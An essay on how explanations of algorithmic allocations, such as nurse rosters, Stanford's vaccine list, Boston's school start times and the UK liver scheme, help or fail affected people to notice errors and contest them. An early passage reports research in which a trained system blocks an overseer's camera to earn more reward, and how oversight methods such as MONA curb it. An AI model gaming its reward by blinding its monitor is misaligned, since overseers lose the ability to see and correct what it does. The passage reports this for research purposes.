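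AlphaGo's reward was exact, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Anyone who doubted Move 37 could wait for the end of the game. A ward has no such final score, so when a strange roster does well on the ward's objective, the roster may be brilliant or the objective may be misspecified.

MONA also depends on the quality of the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reuses the third experiment, a simple game in which the system should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, a system with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. With the best version of this overseer, the system still didn't cheat, but it did the task properly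 only 11.9% of the time. Counting only the cheating would therefore have missed the difference between the two overseers. Heath's training runs were very short, so the system may not have had time to learn the task.

A ward could apply the same idea to its optimizer by accepting only changes whose purpose a manager can see. Suppose three other nurses each rate their current shift 2. Each would rate the next nurse's shift 1 and the remaining shift 9. If each takes the next nurse's shift, the total falls from 6 to 3. But if any two of them swap, one gets a 1 and the other a 9, and the total rises to 12. A manager who judges each swap by its immediate effect will never allow the first one. Seeing that a second swap will bring the total down to 3 lets the manager approve the first and explain to the nurse who gets the 9 why that shift is temporary.

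## Do explanations help people notice errors, or only make them more content?

Nurse A could read an accurate explanation of the roster and still not notice that the roster is wrong. To find out whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers would have to show people correct and misspecified assignments, some with an explanation and some without. Explanations help if they lower acceptance of the misspecified assignments more than acceptance of the correct ones.

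Suppose a hospital's optimizer makes 1,000 assignments, 50 of them wrong. Without an explanation, people contest 40% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The hospital then tries two kinds of explanation.

| | Wrong assignments contested (of 50) | Right assignments contested (of 950) | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| First explanation | 10 | 190 | 200 |
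| Second explanation | 30 | 190 | 220 |

The first explanation only calms people. It halves complaints about both right and wrong assignments, so the number of unchallenged errors rises from 30 to 40. The second explanation lowers that number from 30 to 20. A hospital that only counted complaints would slightly prefer the first. Both explanations cut the complaint rate for correct assignments from 40% to 20%, so a study that used only correct assignments would show no difference between them.

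None of the studies of collective allocation described here tested whether explanations help people notice errors. The students who were less inclined to complain after reading CMAoE's list had all received optimal plans, and the experiment on refused holidays did not vary whether the refusal was a mistake. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people predict something with a computer's help, because the researchers know when the computer is wrong.

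### Catching a computer's mistake

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a simple formula. Everyone who had this help saw the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula itself. In the first experiment, the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

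People who saw a short version of the formula, which used only bathrooms and floor area, were the best at predicting its output. But for the odd apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price it predicted than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better to accept the predicted price, yet those who saw the short formula followed it no more closely than those who used a longer, hidden one.

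The second experiment, with lower prices, had similar results. In both, the effect was clear only for the apartment with three bathrooms. For one with two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the predicted price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's figures distracted people from the strange layout.

Two changes seemed to remove the harm. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they knew anything about the formula, and those who then saw it corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some people read a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula did worse, as before. People who got the warning corrected the price more, and there was no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those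 who didn't.

Nurse A is like the people in the third experiment, because A expected day shifts before seeing any explanation. The ward could also copy the warning from the fourth experiment, for example by noting that B's score for night shifts is a year old.

An explanation can help people catch a mistake if they can see the mistake in the explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

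In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Such a maze is hard to solve alone, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly easy. When people got the route in words instead, such as "left, up, right", they accepted more wrong suggestions than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation.

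In a small exploratory study, the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain.

A nurse facing a month of nights has a lot to gain from checking the explanation. But A can't see B's life at home the way anyone looking at the maze could see its walls, so checking wouldn't show A that B's score is out of date. A can catch an error only where the explanation covers something A knows. If it listed the facts about A that the program had used, A would notice that the medical exemption was missing.

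More recent work suggests that some explanations simply persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, and then predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. When the AI's answer differed from their own, they switched to it in 48% of cases if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

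Some participants also received a text describing which facts about the student had counted most. Each cell shows how often these participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |

The text strongly influenced inexperienced people but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. This resembles the effect of the hospital's first explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because Spillner and colleagues designed the study for a different purpose and did not test these subgroups statistically.

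### What people read, and what they read into it

Some people barely read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

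Someone who gets an odd assignment disagrees with it from the start, so A will probably read the explanation more closely than these averages suggest. Nurses who like their shifts have less reason to read theirs. If a wrong record gives C an easy month, C may never look at the explanation that could reveal the error.

People who do read an explanation may also overestimate how much they have understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged lines and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would put each line in. Shading marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the answer. One group saw the shading in exactly the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part.

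When the shading was in the right place, people correctly predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They predicted 54.4% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55% overlap, the latter hardly better than guessing. Yet 37% of the people at 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct shading. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the shading was fully correct. So if a hospital asked nurses whether they understood an explanation, they could say yes even if it was a bad one.

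A correct explanation didn't guarantee understanding either. Only 14 of the 51 people shown correct shading could describe the pattern the AI used, a peak in one class and a dip in the other.

People can also draw conclusions that an accurate explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation, a counterfactual, listed the smallest changes that would have raised the applicant's score enough for the higher limit. Seven of the nine assumed that the listed items had mattered most to the original score, but a small change to a minor factor may be enough to change the decision.

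The researchers then displayed three kinds of explanation side by side, including one that did rank the factors, but this did not reliably correct the misreadings. One person had wrongly inferred the ranking from another chart. When the new explanation seemed to agree, the person took this as confirmation that the other chart showed the ranking. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either.

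Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out what an explanation can't show, and why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize conclusions that the explanation did not support.

The ward's explanation is easy to misread in similar ways. When A reads that B would lose 10, A may assume that someone has recently asked B about nights, or that the nurses have agreed to minimize the sum. The explanation supports neither conclusion. The ward could add that the program used last year's scores without checking them, so that A would know what to question. Xuan and colleagues tested their chatbot only on credit decisions, so its value for shared plans is unknown.

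### When an explanation makes people less satisfied

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied 71 people in 23 groups who divided snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted them, and an algorithm decided who got what. The participants rated the fairness of the result, read how the algorithm worked, saw a table of everyone's points and items, and then rated the result again. Finally, they could change the division, first individually and then as a group.

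Reading how the algorithm worked did not by itself make people consider the result fair. The table had a larger effect. When it showed that everyone had received items worth a similar number of points, people tended to find the division fairer, even if they had missed their first choice. When it showed uneven shares, people tended to find the division less fair, including some who had been happy with their items until they saw what others had received. One participant no longer thought the result looked fair after noticing that another group member had only about a third as many points as the other two.

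These accounts come from interviews, and Lee and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to show how common each reaction is.

The algorithm maximizes the product of everyone's points, so uneven shares did not mean it had made a mistake. If three people could receive either 60, 60 and 20 points or 40 points each, it would choose the uneven division, because the product is 72,000 rather than 64,000. One participant inferred such an aim from the explanation and objected to it. He would have preferred a smaller gap between the highest and lowest shares, even if the shares were lower. He had seen nothing wrong with the algorithm's standard before he saw its results.

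The explanation worked for this participant because it made him less satisfied. It revealed an objective that he disagreed with and could not have discovered by looking only at his own snacks. A should also become less satisfied on learning that the ward's program doesn't take into account how many months of nights a nurse has already worked.

But a fall in satisfaction doesn't prove that an explanation has revealed a real problem. People may misread the table or want more than their share. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a favourable result affects people's view of an algorithm's fairness more than bias against particular groups does. A rise in satisfaction is no more reliable. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, warn that a style of explanation could artificially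 inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found no positive effect of explanations on how fair people thought a system was. Explanations may have no effect, or they may reassure people when results are fair and alarm them when results are unfair, so that the two effects cancel out in the average. Researchers can tell which is true only if they know which results were fair. The survey lists only 15 of the 97 studies as measuring whether explanations help people detect a system's undesired behaviour.

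People may also dislike what helps them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with features that forced people to think harder about an AI's advice, for example by making them wait for its explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Lee and colleagues also found that explanations could discourage people from objecting. Twelve participants blamed disappointing results on how people had assigned their points, rather than on the algorithm. Seven found it hard to express dissatisfaction because the table suggested that they had done well. One of them had received her second choice and felt unable to complain, since everyone could see how many points she had given it. In another group, two people agreed that one would give an item to the other, who valued it more. A third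 pointed out how many points the giver would lose, and the group left the division as it was. A survey that counted only complaints would have recorded all these people as content.

Every group considered the algorithm's division fair after having the chance to change it, and only 22% of the groups changed it. Some participants had tried other divisions and found nothing better, which is a good reason to accept the original. But the software scored each alternative using the same points that had produced the original division, so the search would have been just as reassuring if someone's points had been wrong.

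Talking to one another could reveal what the points left out. In one group, after a woman explained that she wanted an item for her flight, another participant thought she should definitely have it.

### From predicting prices to accepting night shifts

The prediction experiments probably apply best to people who make decisions about others. An ambulance dispatcher who accepts or rejects a suggested crew is in much the same position as someone who accepts or rejects a suggested price. A screen full of correct figures could distract the dispatcher from the one odd fact about the call.

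The results apply less well to nurse A, who has a personal reason to want the roster to be wrong. Nurse A may be more likely to reject a correct plan than to accept a faulty one, but studies of overreliance measure only how often people accept faulty advice. Mazes also have one correct exit, whereas whether nurse A should work nights depends on B's circumstances and on what the nurses have agreed to aim for.

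Research on perceived fairness doesn't fill this gap. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies. The most common subject was criminal justice, with 11 studies, most prominently on predicting the risk that a defendant poses before trial. A court can release one defendant without detaining another, but a ward that takes A off nights must put someone else on them.

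A better test could combine Lee and colleagues' method with planted errors. Small groups would divide chores they had to do, and the researchers would tamper with some of the plans, for example by using an outdated score, leaving out someone's exemption, substituting an objective the group had rejected, or stopping the solver early. They should report the results for each error separately, since running the solver again may reveal that it stopped too soon but not that a score was outdated. Correct and faulty plans should also be equally unwelcome to the person judging them. Otherwise, people might contest the faulty plans only because those plans gave them worse chores.

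Some of the explanations should be false too. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' study never made a wrong decision, and they suggest that future studies separately vary whether the decision and the explanation are correct. An accurate explanation of a faulty roster, like the one based on B's old score, may lead A to accept an error. A false explanation of a correct roster could lead A to contest a legitimate trade-off.

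Studies should ask participants what they think is wrong with the plan, as well as whether they accept it. Some people in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern. Similarly, a nurse could contest a faulty roster for a mistaken reason, and the ward might then dismiss the complaint and leave the error uncorrected.

An explanation helps people tell wrong assignments from right ones if it raises *w* − *r*, where *w* is the share of wrong assignments that people contest and *r* is the share of right assignments that they contest. In the hospital example, this difference is zero without an explanation, zero with the first explanation and 40 percentage points with the second. Suppose people contest about 40% of assignments and each person judges only one. Researchers would then need about 760 people, split into four groups of 190, to have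 an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point rise in *w* − *r*. That is more than ten times as many people as Lee and colleagues studied. Having each person judge several plans would reduce the number needed, but anyone who found one planted error would start looking for more.

A hospital could check every assignment that someone contests, along with a random sample of those that nobody contests. The sample is essential because nurses wouldn't complain about a faulty roster if an explanation had persuaded them to accept it, so checking only contested assignments would miss the error. The hospital could hardly plant errors in real rosters as a test, since nurses would have to work those shifts.

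## How were public disputes over allocation algorithms settled?

Institutions sometimes unknowingly announce a faulty plan, or announce a sound one that looks faulty to the people it affects. If the dispute becomes public, outsiders can see who complained, how the institution answered and which evidence made a difference. Three such disputes were over vaccine doses at an American hospital, school start times in Boston, and donated livers in the United Kingdom.

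### Seven doctors out of 1,300

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 or so doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. The stated aim, according to Newser, was "an ethical and equitable process". Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, and it was recruiting them for its Covid intensive care teams. The Stanford Daily reported that only seven of them were on the list for these doses (*Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation*, 2020). The list included some senior doctors who were working from home.

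Talking Points Memo describes an email in which a chief resident gave colleagues two reasons: residents had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, and they were young.

This invented example shows how two such rules can combine. Suppose staff get up to 10 points for age and up to 10 for the risk of infection where they work. A 64-year-old professor gets 8 points for age and 6 for a ward they haven't visited since March, for a total of 14. A 29-year-old resident who works in intensive care gets 2 points for age and none for location, because that field is blank. If the hospital fills in the blank with a 9, the resident has 11 points and is still behind. The resident moves ahead only if the hospital also corrects the professor's location score to 0, which leaves the professor with 8, so residents who complained only about the blank would have missed the second error.

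About 100 residents and fellows protested on Friday 18 December. A Stanford director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford's leaders apologized to staff the same day. Stanford then dropped the algorithm and gave residents and fellows more doses. A spokesperson told Palo Alto Online (2020) that the extra doses would come from the first 3,900 the hospital had received.

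The decisive evidence was that only seven of 1,300 residents were in the first round of vaccinations. Everyone agreed that the doses should go first to staff at high risk, and everyone knew that residents were treating Covid patients, so the residents could tell from the count that the allocation was wrong, without needing the formula. A resident who knew only that they had missed the first round could reasonably have supposed that others needed the vaccine more.

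Stanford may also have known about its error in advance. The chief residents wrote, in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), that someone had identified the error on Tuesday and that the leadership decided not to revise the list before releasing it. If so, the hospital had found the fault three days before the protest, but nobody was willing to stop the release. One resident quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* said that program directors and department chairs had also been left out of the decision. Any of them could have told the administrators that residents had no fixed location.

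### Boston's new school day

Boston's dispute was harder to settle, because the plan did most of what officials had asked of it.

Boston staggers its school start times so that one bus can serve several schools. A 1990 policy divided the schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to rotate every five years, but the city never enforced the rotation. By 2017, elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which American paediatricians consider too early.

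Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the optimizer they built for the district. It looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of transport cost and other penalties, using weights the district chooses. Transport cost depends on pairs of schools, because a bus can serve two schools only if their start times fit together. Other penalties depend on one school at a time, such as the penalty for a high school that starts before 8:00.

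The district could have included a penalty for every school whose start time changed. Officials considered limiting such changes but ranked other goals higher. According to The Regulatory Review, they told the School Committee, which governs the district, that they had chosen those goals over "minimizing overall change in the system".

The plan did well on the goals chosen for it. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families learned the new times the next day.

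Boston's plan would change the start times of 84% of the city's 125 schools. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that a city councillor's office counted 17 elementary schools whose times would move by two hours or more. Some would go from 9:30 to 7:15, so the youngest children would finish soon after lunch and need hours of paid care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

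Officials had already said it was "mathematically impossible" to please everyone. This is true of any schedule, so it doesn't show that this one was right.

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, also defended the plan as fairer, using figures for elementary schools that WGBH (2017) reports. Under the old schedule, 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino students. Under the new one, just under half of each group would. The gap would close, but early starts would become more common in every group, including black and Latino students.

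The same plan looked better by another measure. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) reports that, across all ages, about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white students before. Both sets of figures can be correct, since high school students gained many of the later starts. A black parent with a child in elementary school could accept all the figures and still conclude that the plan made things worse for that child.

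Most of the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs and less able to arrange their work around a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. The district's comparison of start times by race didn't measure how hard it would be for each family to adjust.

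On 22 December, Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### An unpopular trade-off or a missing objective?

Judged by the policy the School Committee had adopted, the plan was a trade-off that many people disliked. But Chang's letter suggests that officials had also expected families' daily schedules to stay roughly the same, and none of their chosen goals protected those schedules. If officials did expect this, the objective was misspecified.

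Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports a survey in which 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Bertsimas and colleagues turned the ratings into an average preference score, but the district decided not to optimize it. Parents disagreed even within a single school, and raising the score slightly could require dozens of extra buses.

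That was a reasonable response to the answers, but the survey covered only how people felt about each start time, not how they felt about moving from one to another. A parent who rated 7:30 as tolerable had not agreed to move there from 9:30 with nine months' notice, or to have two children starting at opposite ends of the morning. Parents and students complained in the Bay State Banner that people at earlier meetings had been asked about later high school starts but not about earlier elementary ones. People who disagree about the best start time can still agree that a two-hour change is too much.

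It is unknown how much of the opposition a gentler plan would have avoided. Some families would have lost a good start time under any fair schedule, and they would probably still have objected. The Regulatory Review argues that more stability would have meant less equity. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed limiting changes at any school to one hour per year. The district could have run the optimizer with that limit and published the effect on equity. Ito says in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the MIT team could also have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as a school day that ended at 1:30.

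Individual schools had no such comparison either. The Mildred Avenue school's start time was to move from 7:30 to 9:30, with the day ending at 4:00. A first-grade teacher there, quoted in the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*, pointed out that this contradicted the research behind two of the plan's four aims. The change may have freed buses for other schools. It may also have been nearly arbitrary, because the optimizer gradually improves a random initial schedule, and different initial schedules can lead to different results.

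Solving the problem again with Mildred Avenue fixed at 7:30 would have helped distinguish these possibilities. A run took about 30 minutes, so one computer could have done this for each of the 125 schools in under three days. The district's website instead suggested after-school programs, letters to employers and transfers to another school. WBUR (2017) noted that the suggestions did not include going back to the computer to adjust a single school.

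Boston did keep the team's bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. Families who accepted those routes can't have objected to algorithms in general.

Ito at first supported the protesters but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. He came to believe that people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood its aims. The researchers' meeting with a reporter later led the *Boston Globe* to publish a simulation that showed readers the trade-offs between cost, parents' preferences and students' health, but the city had already dropped the plan.

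### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, this time with Zhen Lian. A new California law required later starts for older students, and the district had to reschedule 133 schools. According to UVA Darden, the researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to find a solution from about 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and put them in a spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose constraints and see the best schedules that remained.

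The district chose new times in April 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, reports savings of more than $5 million a year. A year later, a majority of the nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

The spreadsheet may not deserve all the credit, because San Francisco had other advantages. The law gave the district a reason to act that nobody could blame on an algorithm. Its schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, so families would have to rebuild their routines anyway. Even if a majority approves of a schedule, it can still treat a minority badly.

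The method still addresses a weakness of Boston's survey, because people often discover what they care about only when they see a concrete plan. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three possible start times, or 59,049 possible schedules. One language model played a parent, principal or official with a hidden formula for what they valued, and another used an optimizer to propose schedules. Full conversations found the best schedule by the hidden formula 65% of the time, but single exchanges found it only 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to state every wish at the start.

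Real people may be less consistent than the simulated ones, whose wishes were fixed in advance. Each conversation also had to satisfy only one person. If 133 principals each found the schedule that suited them best, the district would still have to choose among those schedules.

### Who gets the next liver?

The British dispute involved a narrower group of experts and took much longer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018, livers from deceased donors went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre offered them to patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, then introduced a national scheme that ranks most candidates by a Transplant Benefit Score, which compares how long a patient is expected to survive with the liver and without it.

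NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims: to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info.

Critics objected that the score covers only the next five years, which they said disadvantaged younger patients and some patients with cancer. The invented figures below show how a five-year limit can change who comes first.

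| Expected years of life | Patient aged 28 | Patient aged 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without the liver | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.8** | **2.6** |
| Whole life, without the liver | 7 | 2 |
| Whole life, with the liver | 38 | 13 |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **31** | **11** |

The five-year score favours the older patient over the younger one, and a lifetime score would reverse this. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, the five-year limit leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

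One argument for the limit is that forecasts over 38 years are much less reliable than forecasts over five. Another is that the younger patient will probably still be alive when the next liver arrives. But another older patient may outrank them then too, so a young patient, like nurse A, can be passed over every time even if no single decision is a mistake.

The scheme's results were mixed. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that it moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out mortality across the age range. Short-term deaths on the waiting list also fell. As in Boston, how fair the plan looked depended on the measure. An official could cite equal mortality as proof of fairness, while a young patient could object that livers were going to older patients.

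Unlike the Stanford residents, the critics had a published formula. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for transparency so that patients and clinicians could understand the basis for decisions. The researchers in the 2024 study used the ages and blood results of patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit to model how the score would rank them. Doctors with patient records could therefore test a suspicion about a whole age group without asking the authority to run any analysis.

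When the scheme began, PSC Support, a charity for people with a rare liver disease, told patients that the score took account of age, time on the list, blood tests and features of the donor. A young patient could learn from this that age counted, but not how much it counted.

Other surgeons and liver specialists responded to the critics in *The Lancet* in July 2023, and the critics replied in the same issue. NHS Blood and Transplant later opened a formal review. The British Liver Trust said the review would consider patients' views as well as doctors', and that its recommendations would go to senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant. Patients could comment on draft recommendations at an online meeting in September 2025.

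The review was complete by the end of that year. NHS Blood and Transplant announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, would help to lead the changes. It also thanked Doug Thorburn, a co-author of the study by Allen and colleagues that set out the scheme's models, for his work on the review. People from both sides of the argument therefore contributed to the outcome.

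The authority's statisticians wrote that they were helping to introduce any required changes "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged". That isn't possible under any scheme while livers are scarce, because a change that gives a liver to a younger patient means someone else doesn't get it. The authority will owe that person an explanation too.

### What the critics could check

The disputes differed in what people outside the institution could find out before it made its decision.

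| | Results by group | How the plan was computed | Alternative plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Residents counted their own doses | Residents heard two reasons by email | None available to residents |
| Boston | The district published start times by race | Families knew the aims but could not examine the model | Only officials and researchers could run them |
| UK livers | Researchers compared age groups | The formula was public | Doctors could apply the formula to patient records |

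Results by group were enough to settle the dispute at Stanford because nobody disagreed about what the vaccine was for. They could not settle the one in Boston, where people disagreed about the aims and each side had accurate figures. Families there needed to see other schedules, such as one with Wu's one-hour limit, to learn how much less fair or more expensive a gentler change would be. In the liver dispute, figures by age showed that younger patients were losing out, but people needed the formula to trace this to a five-year limit that somebody had chosen and could change.

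Groups also won these disputes, or at least made them public. The residents could fill a hospital entrance, the Boston parents could fill a committee room, and the liver specialists could publish in *The Lancet*. One resident without a vaccine, or one family with a 7:15 school start, would have had the same evidence about their own case but much less chance of getting an answer.

The speed of each settlement also did not depend on the strength of the complaint. Stanford apologized within a day and Boston withdrew its plan 16 days after approving it, while the review of the liver scheme finished more than two years after the critique in *The Lancet*. A withdrawal shows that the opposition was strong, but it can leave a worse plan in place. After Boston gave up its new times, most high school students still started before 8:00. The schedule they kept favoured wealthier neighbourhoods, and its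 promised rotation had never happened.

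## What must affected people be told, and how can they contest an assignment?

Unlike the Boston parents, a nurse with a bad month of night shifts usually has to object alone. To *contest* an assignment is to demand, on stated grounds, that someone review or revoke it. A packer who picks a different box from the one assigned does this informally, but a patient waiting for a liver has no instruction to override. The patient needs grounds for an objection and someone obliged to answer it.

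*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of an explanation. *Justification* shows that an institution is right to use a system at all, for example because it is reliable and treats groups fairly. *Recourse* helps a person get a better result next time, such as by telling a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. *Contestability* gives a person grounds to demand that the institution revoke a decision.

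An explanation can serve one of these purposes and be useless for the others. The ward could justify its program by showing that it has lowered the nurses' total burden. It could offer nurse A recourse by telling them that nurses who train for another unit work fewer nights. Neither explanation would help A discover that B's score is a year old. Offering recourse also means treating the decision as correct and leaving it to the person to change.

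The institution's interests also differ. A bank may gain a customer by helping an applicant qualify for a loan, but it may lose trust or face a claim for damages if it helps an applicant find its mistake. It therefore has a reason to choose an explanation that is true but harmless to itself.

Huang and Grote set a fairly low bar for contesting a decision. The person needs enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, not to overturn the decision. The age of B's score would meet this standard, even though B may still find nights as hard as last year. A higher bar would require A to prove something about B's home life.

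### Which faults can a counterfactual reveal?

Counterfactual explanations, the standard method for recourse, identify which inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Huang and Grote ask how well these explanations help people contest an assignment, which depends on what the fault is.

Counterfactual explanations work best when a decision depends on something that should not count. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to start a complaint. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, had a harder case. A personality test counted against him when he applied for low-skill service jobs. To contest a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have won him an interview. He would also need evidence that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs, but another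 applicant with the same result might not have any.

Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an employer could choose to tell Behm only that a PhD would have got him the job. Some faults appear only when characteristics are combined. Being white or being a man might not have changed the result on its own, but being a white man might have. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

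Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the model's link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object only if he knows all this.

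Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, are a poor way to find wrong data. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. She would notice the error if the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, since her true ratio is already below it. If the bank mentioned some other factor, she would not find out about the error. Huang and Grote propose showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is right.

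That remedy works for Aisha because the wrong figure is about her. On the ward, A can't check the wrong figure because it is about B.

An objection to the goal itself doesn't easily fit this scheme. Huang and Grote limit contestability to single decisions and treat the use of the model as a whole as a question of justification. This division works better for loans than for rosters, because A can't show that a fourth month of night shifts is a mistake without disputing a rule that applies to everyone.

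### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could ask separately about the personality test and about his race, and the employer could no longer choose which answer Behm saw. The number of questions must be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People could use their few questions on the most likely faults, or spread them over different kinds of fault.

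People may not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realized that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, who would help people much as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might explain a headache. This would be expensive, and they don't say how much expense is acceptable. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test the scheme on people.

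On a small ward, a few questions could reveal too much. Suppose burden scores are whole numbers from 0 to 20, and A asks whether A would still get nights with a higher night score. With four such questions, each halving the remaining range, A could find the score at which the roster changes. With only three nurses, that comes close to revealing B's score.

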